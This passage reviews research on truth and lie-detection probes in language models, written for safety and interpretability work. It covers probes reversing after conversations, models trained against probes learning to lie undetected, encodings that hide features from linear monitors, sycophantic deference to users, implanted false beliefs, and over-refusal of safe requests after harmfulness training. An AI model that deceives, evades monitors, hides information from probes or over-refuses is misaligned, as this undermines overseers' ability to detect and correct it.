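A probe can score the same claim differently after different conversations, because the activation at the claim's last token depends on all the text before it. If the score changes, the probe may no longer track truth in that context, or the model's representation of whether the claim is true may have changed.

### Verdicts that reverse during a conversation

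Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, applied a truth probe throughout whole conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions on general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and ran the model on each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". For the probe, they fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the answer word to predict whether the answer was correct. They trained it on 90% of the questions and held out the rest.

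To measure how well the probe separated correct answers from wrong ones, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ_q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q and a⁻ is the wrong one. Suppose two questions have these scores before and after a conversation:

| Question | Correct answer, before | Wrong answer, before | Correct answer, after | Wrong answer, after |
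|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The margin starts at 5 + 2 = 7 and ends at −3 + 1 = −2. A negative margin means wrong answers score higher overall, although the probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly. Like AUROC, the margin does not change when the scores of all answers shift by the same amount.

In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer, then showed it two sample questions with wrong answers. On the held-out questions, the margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the samples. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed.

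The probe may have learned only to detect the answer that the situation calls for, which is normally the true one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, still labelled by the real facts. They then tested the new probe on two longer conversations. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praised the power of chakras (energy centres that some spiritual traditions locate in the body) and eventually called itself a god. Both conversations were scripts that the researchers replayed as if Gemma had written them.

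The margin on general facts stayed roughly the same, but on questions about the topic of each conversation it became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, as their accuracy shows:

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
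| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The probe failed along with the answers, so trusting it over them would not have helped. The chakras result is more convincing than the consciousness result, because the consciousness questions are scored as if the model's lack of subjective experience were a fact, which some philosophers would dispute.

When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the margin reversed much as it had with the replayed script. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, it swung back and forth as the model took each side. Stories labelled as fiction had much less effect. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the margin very little, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed it somewhat more.

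The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as a probe could reliably detect general facts, and it persisted through the later layers. Taking a majority vote across probes at those layers would therefore have repeated the mistake. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one, though this may be because the smallest model makes less use of a long context. CCS, which finds a truth direction without labels, did worse still, often scoring below chance after a conversation even on general facts.

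There were few long conversations, and they used only Gemma models. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it was already answering the consciousness questions at about chance, so there was nothing to reverse.

### Why false statements might make others look true

A possible cause is that true statements in training text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model can then use earlier sentences to predict whether later ones are true. Ravfogel and colleagues built this pattern into the training text of their artificial one-layer model, and they expect it in ordinary writing too.

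The evidence comes from news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. They labelled about 2.09% of mentions "certainly false". If these were scattered at random, both mentions would be false in 0.044% of pairs from the same article, but the actual figure was 0.09%. Finding one false mention therefore raises the chance that another in the same article is false from about 2% to about 4%. This is weaker support than it seems, because such labels usually record whether the article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports a cancelled strike would contain a "false" event without containing a false claim.

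Their small artificial model shows how tracking truth could pay off. Each training text has two subjects, x and x′, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France" followed by "Paris". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. With many possible attributes, knowing which kind of text it is saves the model

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second attribute. This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.8.

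The model detects a mismatch by subtraction. It adds a vector for the attribute it predicts and subtracts one for the attribute that appears in the text, and does something similar for the subjects. If all four vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, a wrong attribute leaves a remainder of length 2, while a correct one makes the vectors cancel. A later step rescales every activation to a fixed length. A true statement leaves a smaller remainder, so the prediction for the second attribute takes up more of that length and the model predicts what it has memorised more confidently.

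This explains only part of the Gemma results. After a false statement, the artificial model's confidence in the facts falls, but it doesn't come to favour falsehoods. It also uses a single signal for the whole text, which fits opposite day, when answers on every subject changed. In the longer conversations, Gemma's representation of general facts held steady while its representation of the topic under discussion reversed. To produce that pattern, Gemma would need to track something narrower, such as what this speaker says about this subject. That would also help explain why a story labelled as fiction had so little effect.

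### How far context turns the truth direction

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the change geometrically in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they had the model support it and refute it, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. Subtracting the activation for the false response from the one for the true response gives a truth vector, v. They then compared the vector with context, v_c, to the one without, v_n:

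θ = arccos(v_c · v_n / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖)), relative magnitude = ‖v_c‖² / ‖v_n‖²

For a frozen probe that points along v_n, the gap between its scores for true and false responses becomes ‖v_c‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between v_n and v_c. If v_c is as long as v_n, the gap halves at 60°, disappears at 90° and reverses at larger angles.

In the early layers the two vectors were almost at right angles. Their directions became much more similar in the middle layers, around layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and then either stayed similar or diverged again. Added context should therefore disrupt a truth probe least in the middle layers, where most truth probes already work best. Context also tended to lengthen the vector. In Llama's last layer, the relative magnitude ranged from 1.01 to 1.34. The formula squares the lengths, so 1.34 means the vector was only about 16% longer.

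Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's last layer, the contradicting passages turned it 13° to 22° further than random text did. This is a concern for a verifier that adds search results to its prompt, because the most useful result often corrects the model. But Adarsh and colleagues always told the model which side to take. Their vectors may partly represent the instructed answer instead of the truth, the same confusion that made earlier probes fail the obedience test.

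### A frozen probe after the user speaks again

Even a short follow-up from the user can distort a probe's output. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions and fitted a probe to predict whether the model's first answers were correct. Tran then froze the probe and tracked its output as the user replied in different ways.

When the user only asked again, 81 wrong answers stayed wrong, but the probe's estimate that they were correct rose by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions the probe hadn't been trained on, the rise was 0.32. The rise was no smaller when the model repeated its answer word for word. The estimate also rose, by 0.64, when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it. Tran concludes that on this model the probe tracks whichever answer the model settles on.

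When the user argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC on held-out questions fell from 0.848 to 0.649. Tran also asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". The AUROC of this simple check barely changed, going from 0.852 to 0.862. An operator who chose the probe because a model's answers can shift toward the user's view would have done better to ask the model directly.

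The result may not generalise. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise on held-out questions, but four other models showed no consistent rise. Tran found the pattern while exploring the data, after both preregistered hypotheses had failed.

### What improved probes under role-play

In their role-play tests, von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer questions as flat-earthers and other characters who deny the facts. The tests used 8,916 answers and 15 roles, including a medieval physician and a wizard from *Harry Potter*. The researchers kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants, so any false answer in character was to a question the model could otherwise get right.

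They also modified an older truth probe one step at a time to see which changes improved it. The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the probe | Role-play, each answer after its own instructions | Role-play, both answers after the role's instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, read at the last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
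| Read at the marker that ends the turn | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Train on statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Add questions whose instructions demand a wrong answer | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Moving the reading position brought most of the improvement on role-play. The end-of-turn marker comes after the whole answer and is the same token every time, so the probe doesn't have to handle differences between final words. But the new position helped little on the obedience test, which only the extra training questions fixed.

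Fictional roles remained the hardest. On Gemma 3 27B, the final probe averaged 0.900 across roles when both answers followed the role's instructions, but only 0.693 for the wizard. The researchers suggest that models have learned so much about these fictional worlds that facts about them are mixed up with facts about the real world.

Oddly, this probe did very well on Gemma 3 27B, while Lampinen and colleagues' probe reversed on the same model. Both teams trained on questions where the instructions demand a wrong answer. But von Klinski and colleagues set up each role with a short instruction and tested a single exchange, whereas the chakras conversation built up its claims over several turns. Von Klinski and colleagues also read the activation at a later token than Lampinen and colleagues did. Running their probe on the chakras conversation would show whether reading at the later token is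 enough to prevent a reversal.

### Acting a part or changing the model's view

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, combined a probe with two behavioural tests. They had Llama-3.3-70B play historical characters such as Darwin and collected claims each character would have accepted but that are now known to be false. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. For the behavioural tests, they wrote a claim into the model's own turn, then either challenged it by saying many experts disagree or asked a follow-up question whose answer depends on the claim.

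Prompting alone got the model to adopt the character every time, but hardly changed how it represented the claims. Several kinds of fine-tuning went further:

| Fine-tuning | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

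The last row involves different claims, many of them about historical atrocities, so its comparison with the other rows is imperfect. Like an actor, the model trained on 300 answers spoke fluently in character but usually withdrew the claim when challenged, often without leaving the role. The model given longer character training mostly stood by the claims, and its activations had also shifted somewhat.

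Probe scores were also loosely related to whether the model defended individual claims. It defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how plausible a claim sounds. Their figures support this, since the outdated claims already scored about 0.38 before the fine-tuning on 300 answers.

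### Whether models can move their own activations

A model that could change its activations on request might be able to deceive a probe on its own. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) found small effects in three of ten open models, at most about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In tests with safety monitors and no written reasoning, the only effect in the requested direction was that one model raised a monitor's score, which makes a flag more likely. With written reasoning, no such effect lasted. Models of this size, up to 32 billion parameters, therefore pose little threat to probes in this way.

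The conversation had a much larger effect. Over a session, the monitors' scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points, whether the models received real or random feedback. A threshold set on single messages may therefore no longer work twenty turns into a chat.

### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a probe labels a false claim true after a conversation. The probe may be misled, with the model still representing the claim as false. The model may have adopted a role in which the claim counts as true. Or it may have updated, treating what it was told as evidence. The probe's score alone cannot distinguish these, but further questions can:

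| Test | Misled probe | Adopted role | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask something that depends on the claim | Answers as if it were false | Answers as if it were true | Answers as if it were true |
| Tell the model to drop any role, then ask again | Answers as if it were false | Answers as if it were false | Answers as if it were true |
| Attribute the claim to a less reliable source | No particular change | Little change | Smaller shift |

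The request to drop the role must not hint that the claim was wrong, because the hint would be new evidence. Lampinen and colleagues ran into this problem when they ended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers. The margin moved much of the way back but did not become positive. It could have moved because the model changed roles or because it had just processed a correction.

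Their other results favour the view that the model was playing a role, as they argue. Gemma's answers changed along with the probe's output, so the probe wasn't simply misreading the model. And a model that had really been persuaded shouldn't switch sides with every turn of an argument.

Tran's repeated question looks more like a misled probe, because the user had offered no new information and the model's own estimate that its wrong answers were true hardly moved. When a user talked the model out of a correct answer, its estimate that its answer was true fell by 0.85. So this 7-billion-parameter model, at least, deferred to the user and gave an answer that it rated as probably false.

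Shapira and colleagues have the best evidence for updating. Besides the effect of credible sources, they found that models followed a wrong suggestion more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose. They then removed 1,000 weights that supported deference to users from two small open models. This also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, though they largely kept their general abilities. When the researchers searched again using only claims from reliable sources, they found about a third of the same weights, so deference and useful updating depend partly on the same weights.

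The simplest way to protect a fact verifier from misleading conversations is to score each claim in a fresh context. Gemma answered 78% of the chakras questions correctly without a preceding conversation, but got none right after one. Claims that refer back to earlier text, such as "he resigned that year", would need rewriting first. A fresh context also removes evidence that the model needs. In Tran's tests on four models, adding a sentence from a search corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors when the sentence contained the answer, and at most 12% when it didn't. A verifier that discards the conversation should therefore keep its retrieved documents, even though those that contradict the model are the most likely to disturb the probe.

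## Whether training against a probe produces honesty or evasion

Scoring each claim in a fresh context doesn't prevent a model from learning to evade a probe during training, because training changes the model itself. Developers can use a probe that detects lies to penalise whatever it flags during training, hoping to make the model more honest. But the model may instead keep lying in ways that the probe misses. The probe's scores improve in both cases, so researchers need another way to check whether the model is telling the truth.

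### A lie detector that helps with labelling

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduces DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one conversation, an entertainment app's notes record that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if it contradicts information in the conversation, so a reader can tell the two replies apart without a probe.

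They used 5% of the data to train a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used the probe in labelling the rest. The set-up assumes that cheap labellers prefer a lie unless they know it is one. Replies that the probe flags go to expensive labellers, who recognise lies. A formula stood in for both kinds of labeller, based on a reward R for each reply:

- 2 for a lie that the probe missed
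- 1 for the truth
- −1 for a lie that the probe flagged

The chance that a labeller preferred the lie to the truth was

exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

which is 73% for a lie that the probe missed. (For a flagged lie the paper gives 5%, but the formula gives 12%.)

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these preferences in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely, so the model learns only from replies already in the dataset. For group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, they first trained a separate reward model on the preferences to score replies. The main model then wrote eight replies to each prompt, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. This lets the model discover kinds of reply that the dataset doesn't contain.

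The table shows three of the trained models and the original. GPT-4o judged which replies were deceptive, and it agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

| Training | Lies the probe caught in labelling | Deceptive replies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, more than 85% of replies were deceptive once the probe's true positive rate fell below about 70%. With DPO, the share of deceptive replies rose only gradually as the probe got worse, and stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. However, the original model already deceived in 22% of its replies, so a rate near 25% is no improvement.

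Cundy and Gleave conclude that whether the model learns honesty or evasion depends on how many lies the probe catches, how freely the model can explore new replies, and how strongly the training keeps it close to an honest starting model.

### Why lying paid

The rewards alone don't explain why GRPO produced so many lies. If the probe catches a share p of the model's lies, Cundy and Gleave calculate that a lie earns on average

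−1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 3p

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, so lying has a higher expected reward only if the probability p that the probe catches a lie is below 1/3. At p = 0.7, a random lie has an expected reward of −0.1, yet models trained at about that detection rate mostly lied.

The simplest explanation is that the models' lies were no longer random. The probe caught 70% of the lies in the dataset, but the incentive to lie depends on how many it catches of the lies the model learns to tell. Lying is advantageous only if the probe misses more than two lies for each one it catches. At the start, it misses three for every seven it catches, so the ratio of missed to caught lies must become about 4.7 times as high. The ratio must become 18 times as high if the probe catches 90% of the dataset's lies, and 38 times as high if it catches 95%. This may be part of why better probes led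 to more honest models.

The probe's scores fit this explanation. In the model that lied 93% of the time, nearly all the lies scored below the threshold used in labelling, but many scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave ran the probe on the original model's activations, not on those of the model in training, so the trained model could get past it only by changing what it wrote. Fact verification is similar, because the operator can keep the model and the probe fixed but can't control who writes the claims.

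Random checks have no blind spot for the model to learn, so rewording a lie can't make it less likely to be caught. In the paper's main example, the probe catches 80% of lies, so the average lie earns −0.4, and the whole procedure uses 54,600 expensive labels on 120,000 replies. Using the same number of labels on randomly chosen replies would catch 45.5% of lies, and the average lie would earn 2 − 3 × 0.455 = 0.64, which is still less than the truth earns. (The paper gives −0.29 for the average lie, which doesn't follow from its formula.) When lies are rare, however, a probe directs expensive labels to them much more efficiently.

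The third factor, staying close to the starting model, enters GRPO through a penalty. Training maximises the average of

R(y) − β × KL

where y is a reply, KL is again the drift from the starting model's predictions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a true positive rate of about 70%, raising β brought deception close to zero, while values below 0.05 led to about 90% undetected lies. With a rate of about 91%, β made much less difference.

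A standard result gives the best possible policy for this objective. It gives each reply a probability proportional to

P₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where P₀ is the starting model's probability. At the paper's usual setting of β = 0.1, the extra point for an undetected lie multiplies its odds against the truth by exp(10), or about 22,000. Even if only one in a thousand of the starting model's replies were an undetected lie, the best policy would lie about 96% of the time. The calculation is only a rough guide, because GRPO used the reward model's estimates and not the rewards themselves. But it suggests that the honest models were honest because training had not found the best policy.

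Cundy and Gleave give a similar explanation. When the probe catches most lies, the reward model has few examples of undetected lies and doesn't learn to recognise them. With a stronger reward model, trained on the rewards themselves, the models stayed deceptive at higher true positive rates. This is worrying for larger models, which usually learn from fewer examples. But the probe also improved with model size, from an AUROC of 0.981 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama to 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter one. GRPO runs on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

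### Training on the activations themselves

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) use probes as the only signal for changing a model's behaviour. The model writes a reply, the probes score the activation at every token, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower those scores. It minimises

(1/T) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β × KL

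where T is the number of tokens, hₜ is the activation at token t, and zₖ is the score from probe k, which is positive for dishonesty. A score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, a score of −0.5 adds 0.5, and a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. Training therefore pushes each activation a little way past the boundary and then leaves it alone. The KL term discourages changes to the model's answers on ordinary prompts.

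With several probes, an activation counts as honest only if it lies on the honest side of every boundary. When the researchers fit the probes, they require each dishonest token to trigger at least one of them, so different probes can specialise in different kinds of dishonesty.

One study compared frozen probes with probes refitted after every model update, in runs that aimed to stop two models from complying with harmful requests. With frozen probes, the first part of the loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refitting the probes reduced harmfulness much further.

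The frozen probes failed because the activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted together, leaving both groups on the same side of the boundary. A new linear probe still separated them, with an AUROC of 0.88 on one model and 0.90 on the other, about the same as before the models were trained.

Scores can shift like this even when training doesn't target the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tracked a frozen probe through reinforcement learning that apparently made no use of it. The probe was meant to detect whether a problem's answer was derivable, and a positive score classified it as derivable. In ten runs, the average score for underivable problems ended between +2 and +13, so the probe typically misclassified them. Derivable problems averaged +22 to +27, and the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so raising the threshold would have fixed most of the errors.

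### How much honesty improved

In their honesty experiment, Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, for 30 updates against probes at layers 20 to 35, and kept refitting the probes during training. They tested the model on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie.

| Probes at each layer | Honesty score |
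|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
| 16 non-linear probes | 0.70 |
| Several linear probes | 0.75 |

The trained models kept their general abilities and answered coherently, often by challenging a false premise. But the researchers picked the most honest version from each run using the same 100 prompts they used to score it, which probably makes the scores somewhat too high. With so few prompts, each score also has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the ranking of the two multi-probe versions could be due to chance.

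The evidence for using several probes is even weaker in the harmfulness runs. Sixteen non-linear probes did better than one linear probe on Llama, but that comparison changes the type of probe as well as the number. Varying only the number, from 1 to 64 on a Mistral model, made little difference.

Fresh linear probes on the honesty-trained models had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original. The test examples came from the same dataset as the probes' training data, so the result shows that the trained models still distinguish honest from dishonest text of that kind, but not that a probe would catch the lies they still tell. On data from MASK, where the honesty gains appeared, a probe had an AUROC of only 0.73 on the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 on the trained ones.

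After each model update, Libon and colleagues ran the same labelled texts through the model again and refitted the probes. This adjusts the probes to changes in how the model represents those texts, but it can't train them to detect a kind of lie that the texts don't include.

The probe loss also doesn't specify what a good answer is. In the harmfulness runs, the models rarely refused outright. Much of their output was disrupted text, particularly from Mistral, and Llama answered a request about making a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas. A low harmfulness score can therefore mean the model has become less coherent, not that it has learned to decline. The trained models mostly resisted two standard attacks better than the originals did, but the researchers hadn't adapted those attacks to the defence, and they say such tests can't establish that a model is secure.

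### Changing the text or changing the activations

A probe's score can affect training in two ways. Suppose c is the penalty that a probe gives to a reply y. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the average penalty, and the direction of that change has two parts:

∇E[c] = E[c × ∇log P(y)] + E[∇c]

Here E is an average over replies, P(y) is the probability that the model writes y, and ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. The first part makes replies with a high penalty less likely. The second changes the activations that a given reply produces, so that the same words get a lower score. Libon and colleagues' method relies on this second part, which developers leave out when they use the score only as a reward.

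Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compared these approaches in two experiments. They work at Goodfire, which promotes using interpretability tools to shape training and offers a platform for training models, so their employer has a stake in the result. In one experiment, a model could cheat on an arithmetic task by opening a file that contained the target number. The other repeated Libon and colleagues' harmfulness experiment. The table shows how well probes worked after training.

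| Behaviour and measure | Before training | How the score was used | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | Both parts | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Cheating (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | Reward only | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.87 | Through the activations | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.87 | Reward only | 0.84–0.86 | – |

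Both approaches nearly eliminated cheating. The original probe lost much more accuracy when training could change the activations directly. In the harmfulness runs, this happened whether the training probe was frozen or refitted. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones. A refitted probe still reached 0.83 to 0.87.

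Using the score only as a reward also has drawbacks. A reward from a frozen copy of the original model cut harmfulness from about 0.70 to 0.01, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for Libon and colleagues' method. But the resulting models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% for Libon and colleagues' method. In longer runs, their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless. The harmfulness experiments used a single run per setting. Cundy and Gleave's probe also affected training only through the reward, and their results show that this can produce evasion.

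### When refitting might hide the information

Refitting has worked well in these experiments, but it could in principle teach a model to store information in a form that no linear probe can read. For example, the model could store c and u × c, where u is the feature to be detected, c is another feature, and each is either 1 or −1.

| u | Possible activations (c, u × c) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
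| −1 | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The two rows have the same average, so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction. No straight line separates the rows either. But multiplying the two numbers always gives u, so later layers can still recover u.

Fel and colleagues found a code of roughly this kind in a small artificial network. They repeatedly removed whatever a linear probe could read about an unwanted feature while the network kept training. When they updated the removal every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear version of the feature between updates, and a linear probe could explain at least 90% of the feature's variation. When they updated it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe could explain at most 1.4%, but a non-linear one could explain 99%. The network was still using the feature, since its accuracy was 0.80 and could have reached only about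 0.65 without the feature.

This was one run of an artificial network, and removing information is more drastic than penalising a score. Fel and colleagues trained language models against harmfulness probes, and non-linear probes outperformed linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04, a gain similar to that in models trained without a penalty. Libon and colleagues refitted their probes after every update and also found that linear probes still worked, but their runs lasted only 30 to 50 updates, which may be too few for such a code to develop.

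### The dispute over training on internals

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should never train on what they learn from inspecting a model, a practice he called "The Most Forbidden Technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes his rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but not on the process that produced it or on the tools they use to examine that process. Mowshowitz argues that developers need those tools to detect misbehavior, and that training on them teaches the model to defeat them.

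Byrnes agrees about language models, but makes an exception for a hypothetical system that keeps its beliefs and desires in separate parts. If the probe reads the beliefs and the reward changes only the desires, training cannot directly alter what the probe reads. Byrnes later added that if such a system happens to deceive in a way the probe misses, the reward will still make it do so more often. The reward probably had the same effect in Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs.

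Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in February 2026 to a blanket ban on training against a model's internals. He argued that all training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and that measures based on internals need not in principle be worse than those based on outputs. Experiments have to settle which training methods damage which interpretability tools. Libon and colleagues cite this argument with approval. But Nanda also worried that repeatedly refitting the probe would be riskier than keeping it frozen, because refitting pushes the model to become unreadable to any probe of that type.

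A compromise is to train on some measures and hold back others. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a post from July 2026, recommends this, provided that the held-back measures don't fail in the same way as the ones used in training. For example, developers could hold back a probe trained on different data and at a different layer. But two probes that look different may still miss the same lies, which is also a problem when combining probes in an ensemble.

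Mowshowitz's side is supported by the GRPO models that lied undetected and the frozen probes that indicated success while harmful behaviour continued. The higher MASK scores support Nanda's side, as do the refitted probes that still worked after training. Results from the artificial network support Nanda's worry about refitting, but results from language models so far do not. The evidence favours Nanda's view that a blanket ban goes too far, but it doesn't show that developers can safely rely on a probe after training against it.

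In a better test, researchers would train larger models for much longer on questions whose answers they already know, then count the lies missed by a probe that was not used in training. Suppose a model tells 400 lies in 1,000 answers and this probe catches 90% of them, so it misses 40. If training cuts the number of lies to 100 but the probe now catches only half, it misses 50, so more lies go undetected even though the model has become more honest. If the probe still catches 90%, it misses only 10, and the training has clearly helped. The researchers would also need to train a second model for just as long without a probe, because ordinary training can shift a probe's scores too.

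## What false training data and routine updates do to a probe

A probe can start giving wrong verdicts even if nobody has trained the model against it. A routine update can cause this in two ways. The model may learn a falsehood, so that the probe reads the model correctly but still gives the wrong verdict. Or the update may leave the model's knowledge intact but shift the probe's scores, so that the old threshold flags far too many claims or far too few. Setting a new threshold corrects the second problem but not the first.

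### Falsehoods that a model has learned

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B on documents that presented a false claim as fact. They did this separately for 24 claims, some absurd and some plausible. They then applied an ordinary truth probe, a logistic regression at layer 35 fitted to 200 true and false statements about categories, such as whether a certain airline is a company.

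For each claim, the researchers wrote 40 questions with two options, one correct and one that matched the training documents. They counted a reversal only when the probe labelled the false option true and the correct option false. The reversal rate was high for most claims, but not for the most absurd ones.

They then checked whether any linear probe could still separate learned falsehoods from real knowledge. They trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and left 20 other topics out of the training. They fitted a probe to 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic.

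| Kind of false claim | Example | Ordinary truth probe | Probe trained to find learned falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Not reversed for the most absurd claims | Finds them |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly reversed | Finds them |
| False version of an event in the original training data | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Mostly reversed | Misses three of five |
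| False version of an event after that data ends | An uprising against Assad failed in December 2024 | Mostly reversed | Misses all |

The result in the last row is the least surprising, because the model's original training data contained nothing to contradict the false versions. The real events were also unexpected, which made the false versions sound more likely. But recent events are a large part of what a news verifier has to check.

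Even when the specially trained probe detects a falsehood, the model may still represent it as true. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe responded not only to falsehood but also to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal or conventional something sounded. The training documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly have detected their style. A falsehood learned from ordinary text might lack those stylistic cues.

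The models' behaviour mostly matched the ordinary probe's results. They used the learned claims in practical tasks, defended the plausible ones through four turns of argument with another model, and gave the same answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Even labelling each training document as false made little difference, except for the absurd claims.

Putting a false claim in the prompt also reversed the ordinary probe's verdicts, but the model gave up the claim much more readily when challenged. The probe's verdict therefore doesn't show how firmly a model holds to a claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) similarly found that even models trained to accept the facts in their prompt gave in to pushback more easily than models that had learned the facts in training.

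The absurd claims had inconsistent effects. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a belief implanted by training may still be role-play or depend on context, and that researchers can check it only with the same imperfect methods they use for any other belief.

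### Repeated falsehoods and the late layers

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied how much of the new training text was false. They continued the training of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France. They did not use a trained truth probe. Their measure was which of two answers the model found more likely:

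ΔLL = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

To compare the true and false answers at each layer, the researchers applied the model's output step to that layer's activation. They then subtracted the logit for the start of the false answer from the logit for the start of the true one. A negative difference means that the model gives the start of the false answer a higher logit. The table shows how often the models wrote the false answer, and the average logit difference near the end of the 3-billion-parameter model.

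| False share of the statements | Answers that gave the false alternative | Average logit difference in the last layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which doesn't match the paper's results at 50%. The shares of false data refer to statements about the chosen facts, not to all of a model's training text. Usually, 25% to 35% of answers were unclear, whatever the share of false data. The models mostly became wrong rather than unsure, so an operator who watches for uncertainty may get no warning.

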